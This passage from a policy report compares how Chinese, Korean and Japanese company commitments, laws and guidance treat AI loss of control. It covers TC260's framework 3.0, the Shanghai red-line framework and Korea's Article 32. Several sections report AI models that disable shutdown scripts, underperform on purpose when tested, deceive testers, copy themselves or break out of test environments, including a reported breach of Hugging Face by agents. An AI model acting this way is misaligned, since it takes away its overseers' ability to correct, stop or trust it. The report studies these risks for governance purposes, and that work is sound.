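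Because a state think tank wrote the text, it also reveals less about the companies than a code of their own would. DeepSeek and Huawei agreed to the wording, but there is no evidence that either asked for the limits to be left out. The state's involvement may also give the promises more force than their voluntary form suggests. Singer notes that recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But regulators haven't simply copied the alliance's risk list. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control in official standards work.

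### The restatement of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Its first five commitments are essentially the same as those from 2024. The English version now translates 安全 as "security and safety", where the earlier translation often had only "safety", but the Chinese title uses the same word as in 2024.

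A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in identifying, assessing and controlling risks. The sixth, on research, changed the most. It now commits companies to preventing risks "in frontier fields" and paying more attention to the misuse (滥用, *lànyòng*) of AI in high-risk scenarios. The references to agents, robots, bias and "uncontrollable elements" are gone.

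Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) concludes that the new version puts slightly more focus on frontier safety but does not define the risks it means. That is fair for frontier safety as a whole, but on loss of control the revision is a step backwards because it removed the only phrase that came close to mentioning it. Neither 失控 nor 可控 (*kěkòng*, "controllable") appears in the Chinese text. The new version still makes a general promise that specialist teams will assess and manage risk, which earns Level 1 on the same generous reading that several Japanese reports received.

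The change probably reflects what worried CAICT at the time. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned in the same session that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But loss of control also came up at the conference. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned in a keynote that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

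Some people inside Chinese companies share that concern. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun, signed a statement by leading scientists in Shanghai that week, which warned that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Stepfun is not among the 22 signatories of the industry commitments.

#### A second round of signing?

Commentators disagree about what companies did in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls the restatement a "second round of commitments" and says DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent". If so, DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, had quietly backed away from its promises. A critic calls this account highly misleading, arguing that the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, which companies could not yet have signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed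 how it was carrying out the original commitments.

The text supports the critic on the main point. It was published without a list of companies, and members of CnAISDA "solemnly launch" it. CnAISDA's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, not AI companies. CAICT's later figures also refer to the 2024 version, which 22 companies have signed. Of those, 18 disclosed 43 practices under its six headings. A list of companies for the newer text does not seem to exist, so DeepSeek's absence from one is no evidence that it withdrew.

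The restatement is best understood as a revised text rather than a "work plan", because it consists of seven full promises in the same style as the originals, and CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put them into practice. No company has visibly signed it, so the 2024 signatories remain committed to looking for "uncontrollable elements" in agents, even though the newest version of their commitments no longer mentions such elements.

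### The Shanghai framework

At the same conference, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also called SafeWork-F1. Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institute that belongs to CnAISDA and trains its own models. The framework is a guideline for developers of general-purpose AI. It covers finding risks, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating the risks, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

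Concordia AI lists seven areas in which the framework sets limits and warning indicators:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that runs autonomously and without control
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of its own ends
- self-replication
- collusion

Loss of control is one of the framework's main categories, alongside misuse and systemic risks. Two of the four signs used in this report, deceiving testers and self-copying, have their own areas. There is no separate area for resistance to shutdown, though a test for scheming might well reveal it.

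The thresholds are either red lines, which mark outcomes judged unacceptable, or yellow lines, which give early warning based on concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. For self-replication, a red line might be a model whose copies have spread across servers to the point where no one can remove them. A yellow line might be a model that manages to copy itself to a second machine during a test. Early warning matters a great deal for loss of control because it may be too late to act once a model has crossed such a red line.

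The idea goes back to Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, who proposed in 2024 that AI safety should improve in proportion to AI's capabilities. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line on a graph where the two rise together, and suggested applying it through yellow and red lines.

A companion report assessed 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed the framework's lines. Its updated version 1.5, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 15 February 2026), again covers strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

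This puts the framework at Level 3, more clearly than Naver's 2024 text, because the framework describes what its authors are looking for. It is also evidence against the rivalry view, because a state-backed Chinese laboratory chose to write a risk list that closely resembles those of American developers. As for the capability view, people at the laboratory evidently thought the models of 2025 were worth testing for these risks.

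But the framework is a guideline, so a company promises nothing until it adopts the framework, and it isn't clear that any Chinese company has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed, among other things, to publish a framework of this kind. Three Chinese firms had signed by early 2025, and AI Frontiers found later that year that none of them had fulfilled the commitments.

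Whether any company published its own framework in 2026 is also unclear. The strongest hint of one is Zhipu's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in September 2026. A staged release lets a developer observe early use before giving everyone access, which is especially valuable for a model with open weights. But companies also stagger releases for commercial reasons or because they are short of computing power. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell what would have led Zhipu to stop the release.

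### Levels of the Chinese documents

As with the Korean companies, an open level is not evidence of an omission.

| Document | Date | Risk categories present | Nearest wording to loss of control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, compliance requirements as CAICT describes them | Described in January 2026 | Personal information, content safety, model safety, intellectual property | Not established | Open |
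| Tencent, safety governance and security tools as CAICT describes them | Described in January 2026 | Software vulnerabilities | Not established | Open |
| Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, own codes | None given | Not established | Not established | Open |
| China AI Industry Alliance, AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | Data poisoning, privacy, infrastructure security, bias, discrimination | "Uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | 2, read generously |
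| CnAISDA, restated commitments | July 2025 | Data poisoning, privacy, infrastructure security, misuse in high-risk scenarios | Specialist teams that assess and manage risk | 1, read generously |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, collusion | Red and yellow lines for deception and self-replication | 3 |

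## What Korea's AI Basic Act requires of the most powerful models

Korea's AI Basic Act is binding law, unlike the Shanghai framework, which describes loss of control in detail but is voluntary. The Act's safety duties, however, are so general that a company could probably comply without ever considering loss of control. They also probably don't apply to any Korean model yet.

This makes the Act a good test of the state view, the idea that company codes can leave out loss of control because governments deal with it. That is true in Korea only if someone has a legal duty to deal with loss of control and that duty covers the companies that publish the codes.

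### Three sets of duties

The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it is about building an industry. Going by the official English headings from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), 17 articles concern AI technology and the AI industry, while six (Articles 31 to 36) cover companies' duties. The Act exempts AI for national defence or security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

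The first set of duties, in Article 31, covers transparency: a company that offers generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what the AI produces. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains that the science ministry accepts an on-screen logo while the content stays inside the service, but wants a watermark once somebody downloads it. For deepfakes, people must be able to recognise the mark themselves. These rules help viewers tell where a video came from, but they don't affect whether anyone can stop the model that made it.

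The second set applies to high-impact AI, which the Act defines mainly by field of use. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten fields, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending. A company that provides such AI must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, assign people to oversee it and keep records. Naver borrowed the high-impact category for its second framework.

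The ministry's guideline on these duties calls for error detection and kill switches, the most concrete control measures in the scheme. But it applies only in the listed fields, so AI that runs a waterworks would need a kill switch, while even a highly capable agent that maintains a software company's servers would not. Park also objects that the guideline puts this duty on developers, who usually can't intervene once a customer is running the system.

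Very few systems fall into the high-impact category. The ministry's guideline limits the category to fully automated systems in many fields. The Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details of the Act, exempts self-driving cars, nuclear facilities and some others from all or part of the duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector. In January 2026 the ministry said that few uses of AI other than highly automated cars met the definition, and that the rules targeted future risks. In September it was revising the guideline to make the criteria more specific, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과…* (2026).

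Park's main complaint is that the Act mostly protects "users", and the ministry counts a business that deploys AI as a user. If a company buys software to screen job applicants, the law protects the company but not the applicants. This would be a serious flaw in a rule on loss of control, because most of the people harmed would have no contract with anyone involved.

Only the third set of duties, in Article 32, depends on the model itself. It covers what Korean rules call high-performance AI.

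### Who has to comply with Article 32

The decree sets three tests, and a system must meet all of them:

1. Its training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. Its risks could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The first test is easy to apply to a language model, because a standard approximation gives the amount of computation:

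training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, which is about one thirty-fifth of the threshold.

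LG's EXAONE 4.0 is close to this example. According to LG's technical report, the larger version has 32 billion parameters and LG trained it on 14 trillion tokens. That gives about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about 1/37 of the Act's threshold.

It is harder to tell whether larger Korean models reach the threshold. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, would reach 10^26 operations after about 22 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for every token. Most models of that size use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If a tenth were active, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of the threshold. Park (2026) states that no Korean model reaches it.

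The threshold of 10^26 FLOPs (with a lowercase s) is a number of floating-point operations, but people often misread it as FLOPS, the number of operations per second. An English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 announcement contains this error. The fastest public supercomputers perform on the order of 10^18 operations per second at standard precision, so a threshold of 10^26 per second would require a machine about a hundred million times faster.

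A rich company could reach a total of 10^26 operations. A developer with 4,000 graphics processors, the number in Naver and LG's joint security project, would need about two years if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100. With chips twice as fast, it would need one year.

The rules on which computation counts towards the total are less clear. The ministry has drafted a notice (a binding rule) on how to carry out Article 32. BSA, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, responded in *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but a company may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to better performance. The draft doesn't define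 a substantial contribution, so a developer slightly over the threshold would have an incentive to claim that some of its training runs didn't make one.

The draft also covers any company whose "substantial modification" brings a model within Article 32. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 1.5 × 10^25. If the model meets the other two tests, the second company has all the duties, including for training it never saw, and the first has none. BSA reasonably finds this unfair and proposes that the second company should answer only for the risks of its own changes. But then nobody would have to answer for the original training, which could easily be the source of a tendency to deceive testers.

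### What a covered company has to do

Article 32 first requires the company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle. In principle, this includes risks during training and internal use as well as after release. This is a strength because a model could undermine its developer's control before any customer has access to it.

But the article doesn't list the risks or set capability thresholds, and it has no rule about when a company must stop. The draft notice defines risk as the likelihood and potential severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a new model deliberately does badly on safety tests. Deceiving a tester harms nobody at the time, but it makes later harm more likely, so a careful developer would assess it. A less careful one could report that it had found no evidence of harm and release the model.

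Second, the company needs a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The draft notice adds a timetable:

- Within 24 hours of learning of an incident, the company tells the ministry that it has happened.
- Within 7 days of that first report, it describes its initial response.
- Within 15 days of the first report, it explains the cause, the damage, how it has dealt with any remaining risk and how it will prevent a repeat.

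These deadlines are fairly strict. According to BSA, the EU's AI Act normally allows 15 days for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive ones. California's law on frontier AI also allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. BSA wants more time for the first report and no fixed deadline for the last one. It also objects that the draft is unclear about whether the deadline runs from when a company suspects an incident or from when it confirms one. This matters especially for loss of control, because if a model hides what it is doing, its developer could suspect an incident for weeks without being able to confirm it.

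A bigger problem is that the draft covers only incidents in which harm has already occurred. California's law, which BSA quotes, also covers some incidents that have caused no harm. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape control or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. If a Korean company's agent disabled its own activity log and an engineer caught this before it caused harm, the company would probably not have to report it.

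BSA's proposed remedy would make this worse. BSA wants the ministry to tie incidents to specific harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage, which would exclude near misses. It reasonably warns that a vague duty to report could lead companies to assess fewer risks. Companies could easily drop loss of control, because neither the Act nor the decree names it as a risk they must look for.

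Finally, the company must submit the results of these steps to the minister. Article 32 doesn't require it to publish them, so outsiders might never learn whether it considered loss of control.

### Where loss of control would fit in

Neither Article 32 nor the decree's three tests mention loss of control, autonomy or deception, and neither do the definitions that BSA quotes from the draft notice. The Act does require human oversight, but in Article 34, which covers high-impact AI.

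The ministry's safety guideline of January 2026 is the most likely place for a more specific list. Korea's AI Safety Institute was responsible for preparing it, and Park describes its requirements as rigorous and aimed at the specific risks of frontier AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* summarises it as covering "reasonably foreseeable risks", continuous monitoring, internal escalation and reports to the authorities. After the incidents of 2026, it would be hard to argue that an agent breaking out of its test environment is unforeseeable. But the guideline is only a reference document, so even a detailed section on deception would not create a new duty.

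| Text | Legal force | Nearest wording to loss of control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Binding | Risks throughout the life cycle; safety incidents | 0 |
| AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Binding, for high-impact AI | Human management and oversight | 1 |
| Enforcement Decree, tests for Article 32 | Binding | Broad and serious effects on life, safety or rights | 0 |
| Draft safety notice, definitions | Binding once final | Harm from an AI malfunction or similar cause | 0 |
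| Safety guideline | Reference only | "Reasonably foreseeable risks" | Open |
| Guideline on high-impact duties | Reference only | Kill switches, standards for human involvement | 1 |

The government also adopted national AI ethics principles in August 2026. They rest on human dignity, the public good and the sustainability of humankind, according to *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (정, 2026). The preface sorts worries about AI by scale. For individuals, it lists excessive dependence on AI and weaker human autonomy, which is close to passive loss of control. For humanity as a whole, it lists the burden on resources and the environment and the effects on future generations, but not active loss of control.

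### The amendments so far

The government amended the decree on 20 July 2026, but for other purposes. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists public procurement, support for vulnerable groups, funding for start-ups and AI research institutes. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the draft counted job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region among the vulnerable because they have less access to expensive AI services. A month after the amendment, BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26.

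The safety notice has taken longer. The ministry published first drafts of two notices and five guidelines in September 2025, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025). The safety notice was still a draft when BSA commented on 24 August 2026 and asked the ministry to postpone it.

BSA's reason was that the Act may change. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to look for improvements to the Act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether computation is still the right measure, whether the duties should apply to models or to whole systems, and who should bear them. The government's AI action plan also calls for amendments, according to Park. A bill introduced in April 2025 would have delayed enforcement of the Act by three years, but it failed to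 win support in committee. No bill to rewrite Article 32 appears to have followed.

### Fines and the grace period

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about 21,000 US dollars, and a company can't be fined directly for neglecting its duties under Article 32. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea (for some foreign companies), and disobeying the minister's order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that never tested for dangerous abilities would therefore first receive an order, and would be fined only if it disobeyed.

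The fine is less than a six-thousandth of the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations. On the assumptions used above, that much computation takes about 69 million processor-hours, which would cost roughly 140 million dollars at two dollars an hour. A large developer would worry much more about an order from the minister and the resulting publicity.

For now, even this is mostly theoretical. The ministry promised a grace period on fines of at least a year, until late January 2027 or later. In the meantime, it investigates only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

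When the Act took effect, the government held that Article 32 covered no existing model, which was already debatable. Park cites estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26, though Park calls such figures speculative. If they are roughly right, both models met the first test, and the government's view must have rested on the other two tests or on the lack of official figures.

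That view has since become harder to defend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is plainly state of the art, and *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026) reports that some call it the first artificial general intelligence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it is also hard to argue that such models pose no broad risk. But the ministry does not seem to have announced that any model is now covered, and its work on a binding notice suggests only that it expects to need one.

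### Too heavy or too light

Industry groups object that the Act burdens companies. In December 2025, BSA asked for the suspension of Articles 31 to 36, which contain nearly all the duties discussed here. The US think tank ITIF criticises the Act's "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). In the Korean version of the paper, ITIF argues that computation thresholds, labels and high-impact designations add paperwork rather than real accountability.

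Civil society groups, by contrast, think the rules are too weak. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* reports that they called the regulation "virtually non-existent", and that many critics find its definition of high-risk AI far too narrow. An article from APC, a network of civil society organisations, argues that it is not too early to regulate because AI is already harming people in Korea. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* also criticises the 2025 draft of the decree.

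Both complaints can be right because they apply to different parts of the Act. Many companies have to label their content, and a firm close to one of the high-impact fields may pay lawyers just to learn that it is exempt. Article 32 hardly burdens most Korean developers, who can calculate their training compute in a minute from the number of parameters and tokens they used. Any real burden falls on foreign developers, and perhaps on companies that fine-tune very large models. On loss of control, then, the critics who say the law covers nobody have the better case.

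It can still make sense to pass a rule before any model falls under it, provided the rule starts to apply in time. A fixed computation threshold may not ensure that. Suppose developers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. In five years, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would need about 3 × 10^24, only slightly more than LG used for EXAONE 4.0. The leading companies would probably stay above the threshold, because they keep using more computation. Companies a few years behind them, which is roughly where Korean developers are, could reach today's frontier without ever crossing it. This lends some support to ITIF's complaint about blunt triggers, although the complaint is a better argument for testing models' abilities directly than for dropping the duties.

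According to 박, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September 2026 that slowing down is a very different matter for a country that is still catching up than for a leading one. Bae wants Korea to accelerate, but with brakes that work. Article 32 is the obvious candidate for such a brake, but it doesn't yet apply to Korean models. Naver gave the Act as one reason for replacing its 2024 framework, but the Act doesn't require Naver to carry out the checks for loss of control that it dropped. For now, a Korean developer has to make such checks only if its own rules or promises require them.

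## What Chinese and Japanese government guidance says about loss of control

China's main guidance describes loss of control in some detail but isn't binding, whereas Korea's binding duties for powerful models don't mention it. Japan's guidelines for business are also voluntary, and their general principles come no closer to the risk than a request that companies keep AI controllable.

### Three versions in three years

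TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates the first release to 9 September 2024. Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a future risk. As The Straits Times summarises it, nobody could rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

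In Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might precede loss of control, and it adopted the governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that guides the committee's work, said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. By contrast, the industry had dropped "uncontrollable elements" when it restated its own commitments two months earlier.

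TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, keeps the principle and applies it to the behaviour of AI agents. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether this will outrun human foresight and control, but does not predict that it will.

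The more important change is in the list of risks. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models refused to shut down and kept working, for example by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
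- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and got into real systems outside it.

These examples cover three of the four signs of loss of control, and the earlier versions already included self-copying. The last example closely resembles the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, though TC260 names no company. If that is the source, TC260 added the incident to national guidance about two months after it was reported. Korea would have to amend a statute or a decree to do the same, so voluntary guidance can at least be updated faster.

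### How version 3.0 sorts and grades risks

TC260 divides risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology itself, including models, algorithms, training data and computing equipment.
- **Application risks** arise when people put AI to use, for example in agents, robots or cyberattacks.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. TC260 includes here the possibility that AI escapes human control.

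Each of the three risk categories includes a form of loss of control. A model refusing to shut down is an inherent risk, listed alongside hallucination, which suggests that it is seen as a technical defect for the developer to fix. An agent deciding by itself to attack a computer system because that helps it finish a legitimate task is an application risk. Actual escape from human control is a derivative risk.

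The countermeasures follow the same three classes, so each problem goes to people who know something about it. But in a real incident the problems are likely to occur together. Suppose a model hides an ability from its testers and later, while working as an agent, uses it to break into another company's servers. The model team would look at the hidden ability and the security team at the break-in, and it's not obvious who would notice that both were part of the same event.

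TC260 lists four groups of risks for agents, and a nine-page appendix explains how to manage them. An agent that buys supplies for a factory, for example, might have permission to spend more than it needs to, or somebody might steal its credentials. It might misunderstand the goal or drift away from it while planning. A plug-in it calls might contain malicious instructions. It might store false information in its memory and act on it months later. Most of these are ordinary security problems caused by an attacker or a careless administrator, and only the planning risk clearly includes an agent that goes wrong by itself.

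TC260 warns that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards. It also warns that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair all the copies at once. This second warning is frank, given that China's leading developers mostly publish their weights. Sheehan and Singer had already found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in 2025.

The list also includes a complaint about unnamed countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The complaint plainly expresses resentment of American policy, yet the same document describes models that resist shutdown. On the rivalry view, one would expect the resentment but not the description of shutdown resistance.

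Risks are then graded by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it, and the measures are supposed to match the grade. Intelligence is the valuable dimension for loss of control, because Naver's matrix and SoftBank's risk levels both lack it. But the scheme will work for this risk only if high intelligence can raise the grade on its own. Otherwise a very capable agent with few users could get less attention than a popular chatbot.

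### What it asks of developers

Principle 1.5 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Much of this work falls to the state. For companies, TC260 provides separate guidelines for four stages: developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them.

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, says that companies bear the main responsibility and should build safety into every step of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. They should have internal rules and emergency procedures to discover, locate and deal with problems. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, describes three layers of assessment, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. Testers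 are meant to keep changing the content and scope of the tests as the technology develops.

This would be a good system if it were complete, but Wang Zhiwei, one of the officials involved, says parts of it are missing. Wang, who works at the CAC's data and technology support centre, another of the drafting bodies, told state television that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. If China still lacks regular tests of guardrails, it probably also lacks regular tests for models that pretend to be weaker than they are, since those tests are harder to design.

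Version 3.0 is not law. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. In the Chinese version, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, and adds that companies should therefore meet it themselves first. Wen also expects companies that follow it to gain users' trust.

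A Chinese developer therefore has more reason to follow the framework than its legal status suggests, particularly if the official who uses it to assess the developer also decides whether its next product can launch. But this applies only to the things officials choose to check. They have years of experience checking for illegal content, but much less checking whether a model resists shutdown. TC260 also calls promoting innovation the first priority and wants regulators to leave companies room for trial and error. An official choosing between delaying a popular model and accepting some uncertainty about its behaviour could find support for either choice.

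### Companies among the drafters

Companies helped write at least two of the three versions. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that "leading enterprises" took part in version 2.0, and TC260 credits companies in the preface to version 3.0. The preface does not name them, and the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names only the two state bodies mentioned above.

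If large model developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek were among the companies that worked on the text, ignorance could not explain why their own promises leave out loss of control, because the text describes that risk. The capability explanation, that companies think the risk is irrelevant to Chinese models, would also be somewhat weaker, because these developers would have had a chance to say so.

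The most likely explanation in that case is that companies are willing to have the state name a risk that they would rather not name themselves. A national framework applies to all competitors equally and doesn't imply that any particular product is dangerous. If a company writes in its own code that its models might resist shutdown, journalists and customers will read that as a statement about the company itself.

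However, TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, and the companies it consulted could have been mostly security vendors. Even a model developer might have commented only on the data chapters. Participation shows that a company had access to the discussion, but it is weaker evidence that the company agreed with every paragraph.

### Xi Jinping's speech and the rules on agents

Part of version 3.0 comes almost word for word from President Xi Jinping's address on global AI governance, which opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the passages that MIRI quotes, Xi said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He then called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI always under human control. Two months later, TC260's principle 1.5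 listed the same four measures in the same order.

The framework seems to have influenced Xi as well. He also asked the authorities to watch the intrinsic and derivative risks of AI, which are two of the framework's risk classes, and the call to prevent loss of control had been a TC260 principle since 2025. Xi had made a narrower commitment to human control in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

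A president's speech creates no duty for a company, but Chinese officials learn from it which subjects are safe to raise and worth pursuing. A regulator who asks a developer about shutdown tests can now cite the president. The speech also makes it hard to argue that a Chinese company stays silent about loss of control for fear of contradicting the government.

In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued the most specific Chinese text on agents, a set of joint guidelines formally called "implementation opinions". Sinocism's translation defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, and gives the purpose as promoting their "standardized application and innovative development". Chinese opinions of this kind are policy documents and normally have no penalties of their own. China therefore doesn't seem to have a binding rule on agents that escape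 control, although a foreign ministry official said in August that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

Apart from the duty to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, the guidelines say that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This principle is sound for an agent that asks before it pays a bill, but harder to apply to one that takes a thousand small steps overnight, because approving each step could be as much work as doing the task. It also offers no protection against the models in TC260's box, because the user no longer has the final say once a model has disabled its shutdown script.

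The ability to block an agent is more useful, because it can work without the agent's cooperation if the developer builds it where the agent can't access it. If the guidelines become binding, this part would do the most to prevent loss of control.

### Japan's guidelines, law and plan

Japan's main guidance for companies is the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). The communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) first issued the guidelines in April 2024, and version 1.2 is dated 31 March 2026. The ministries describe them as soft law "without any legally binding force" and explain that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The government sets out what companies should aim for, and companies decide how to get there. The main sanction is that a company may lose business if society sees its efforts as inadequate.

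The guidelines don't mention loss of control in their definitions or in their principles on human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, which apply to every company that develops, provides or uses AI. The nearest wording is in the safety principle, under which companies should ensure "controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", including regular and objective monitoring. How much control they need depends on the severity and likelihood of possible rights violations, including those that result from "unintended AI behaviors". Companies should also decide in advance how to respond if an AI system becomes unsafe.

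According to another sentence, companies should develop, provide or use AI "within the range in which the AI business actor can control". The ministries were most likely thinking of misuse, such as a customer using a translation tool to give medical advice, because the sentence is under the heading "Proper use" and goes on to mention damage from uses that deviate from the intended purpose. Read literally, the quoted words would forbid a company to train a model that it might be unable to stop, which would be the strictest rule in any of the documents compared here.

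The security principle in the Japanese text aims to prevent unauthorised people from altering an AI's behaviour or stopping it, which is reasonable for a system that runs a railway. TC260's box covers the opposite case, in which authorised people try to stop the AI and fail.

Version 1.2 defines AI agents as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously to achieve a specific goal. It also defines physical AI, which acts on its own strategies "without human intervention". The general principles treat control as something that a company has and should maintain, and don't address what happens when such a system won't accept intervention. The principles are at Level 1. They address passive loss of control better than most texts, because they warn of excessive dependence on AI and recommend that people who approve an AI's judgement first think through the reasons independently.

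The guidelines also include the Hiroshima Process guiding principles. The related G7 code warns about self-replication, but the companies' 2025 reports to the OECD suggest that the warning had little effect.

The AI Promotion Act, which came fully into effect in September 2025, adds little on loss of control. It encourages AI research and use, and has no penalties for companies. The dangers it names are crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can give companies guidance and advice. In December 2025 the government adopted a further guideline under Article 13, again to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts", and the cabinet adopted a national AI plan under the Act. The plan directs ministries, so it would not put a duty on companies even if it covered loss of control.

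### Whether guidance makes company statements unnecessary

None of these texts legally requires a company to test a model for loss of control, publish the result or stop a release, so none creates the duty that the state view depends on.

| Text | Legal force | Nearest wording to loss of control | What it asks of companies | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework 1.0 and 2.0 | Guidance | AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control | Not compared here | At least 2 |
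| TC260 framework 3.0 | Guidance, usable as a benchmark by regulators | Refusing shutdown, deceiving testers, breaking out of tests | Assess themselves, prepare emergency procedures, build safety into each stage | At least 2 |
| Joint guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Policy document | "Operational loss of control" | Be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | 3, read generously |
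| Japan, AI Guidelines for Business 1.2, general principles | Guidance | "Controllability"; "unintended AI behaviors" | Monitor, analyse risks, plan responses, explain known risks | 1 |
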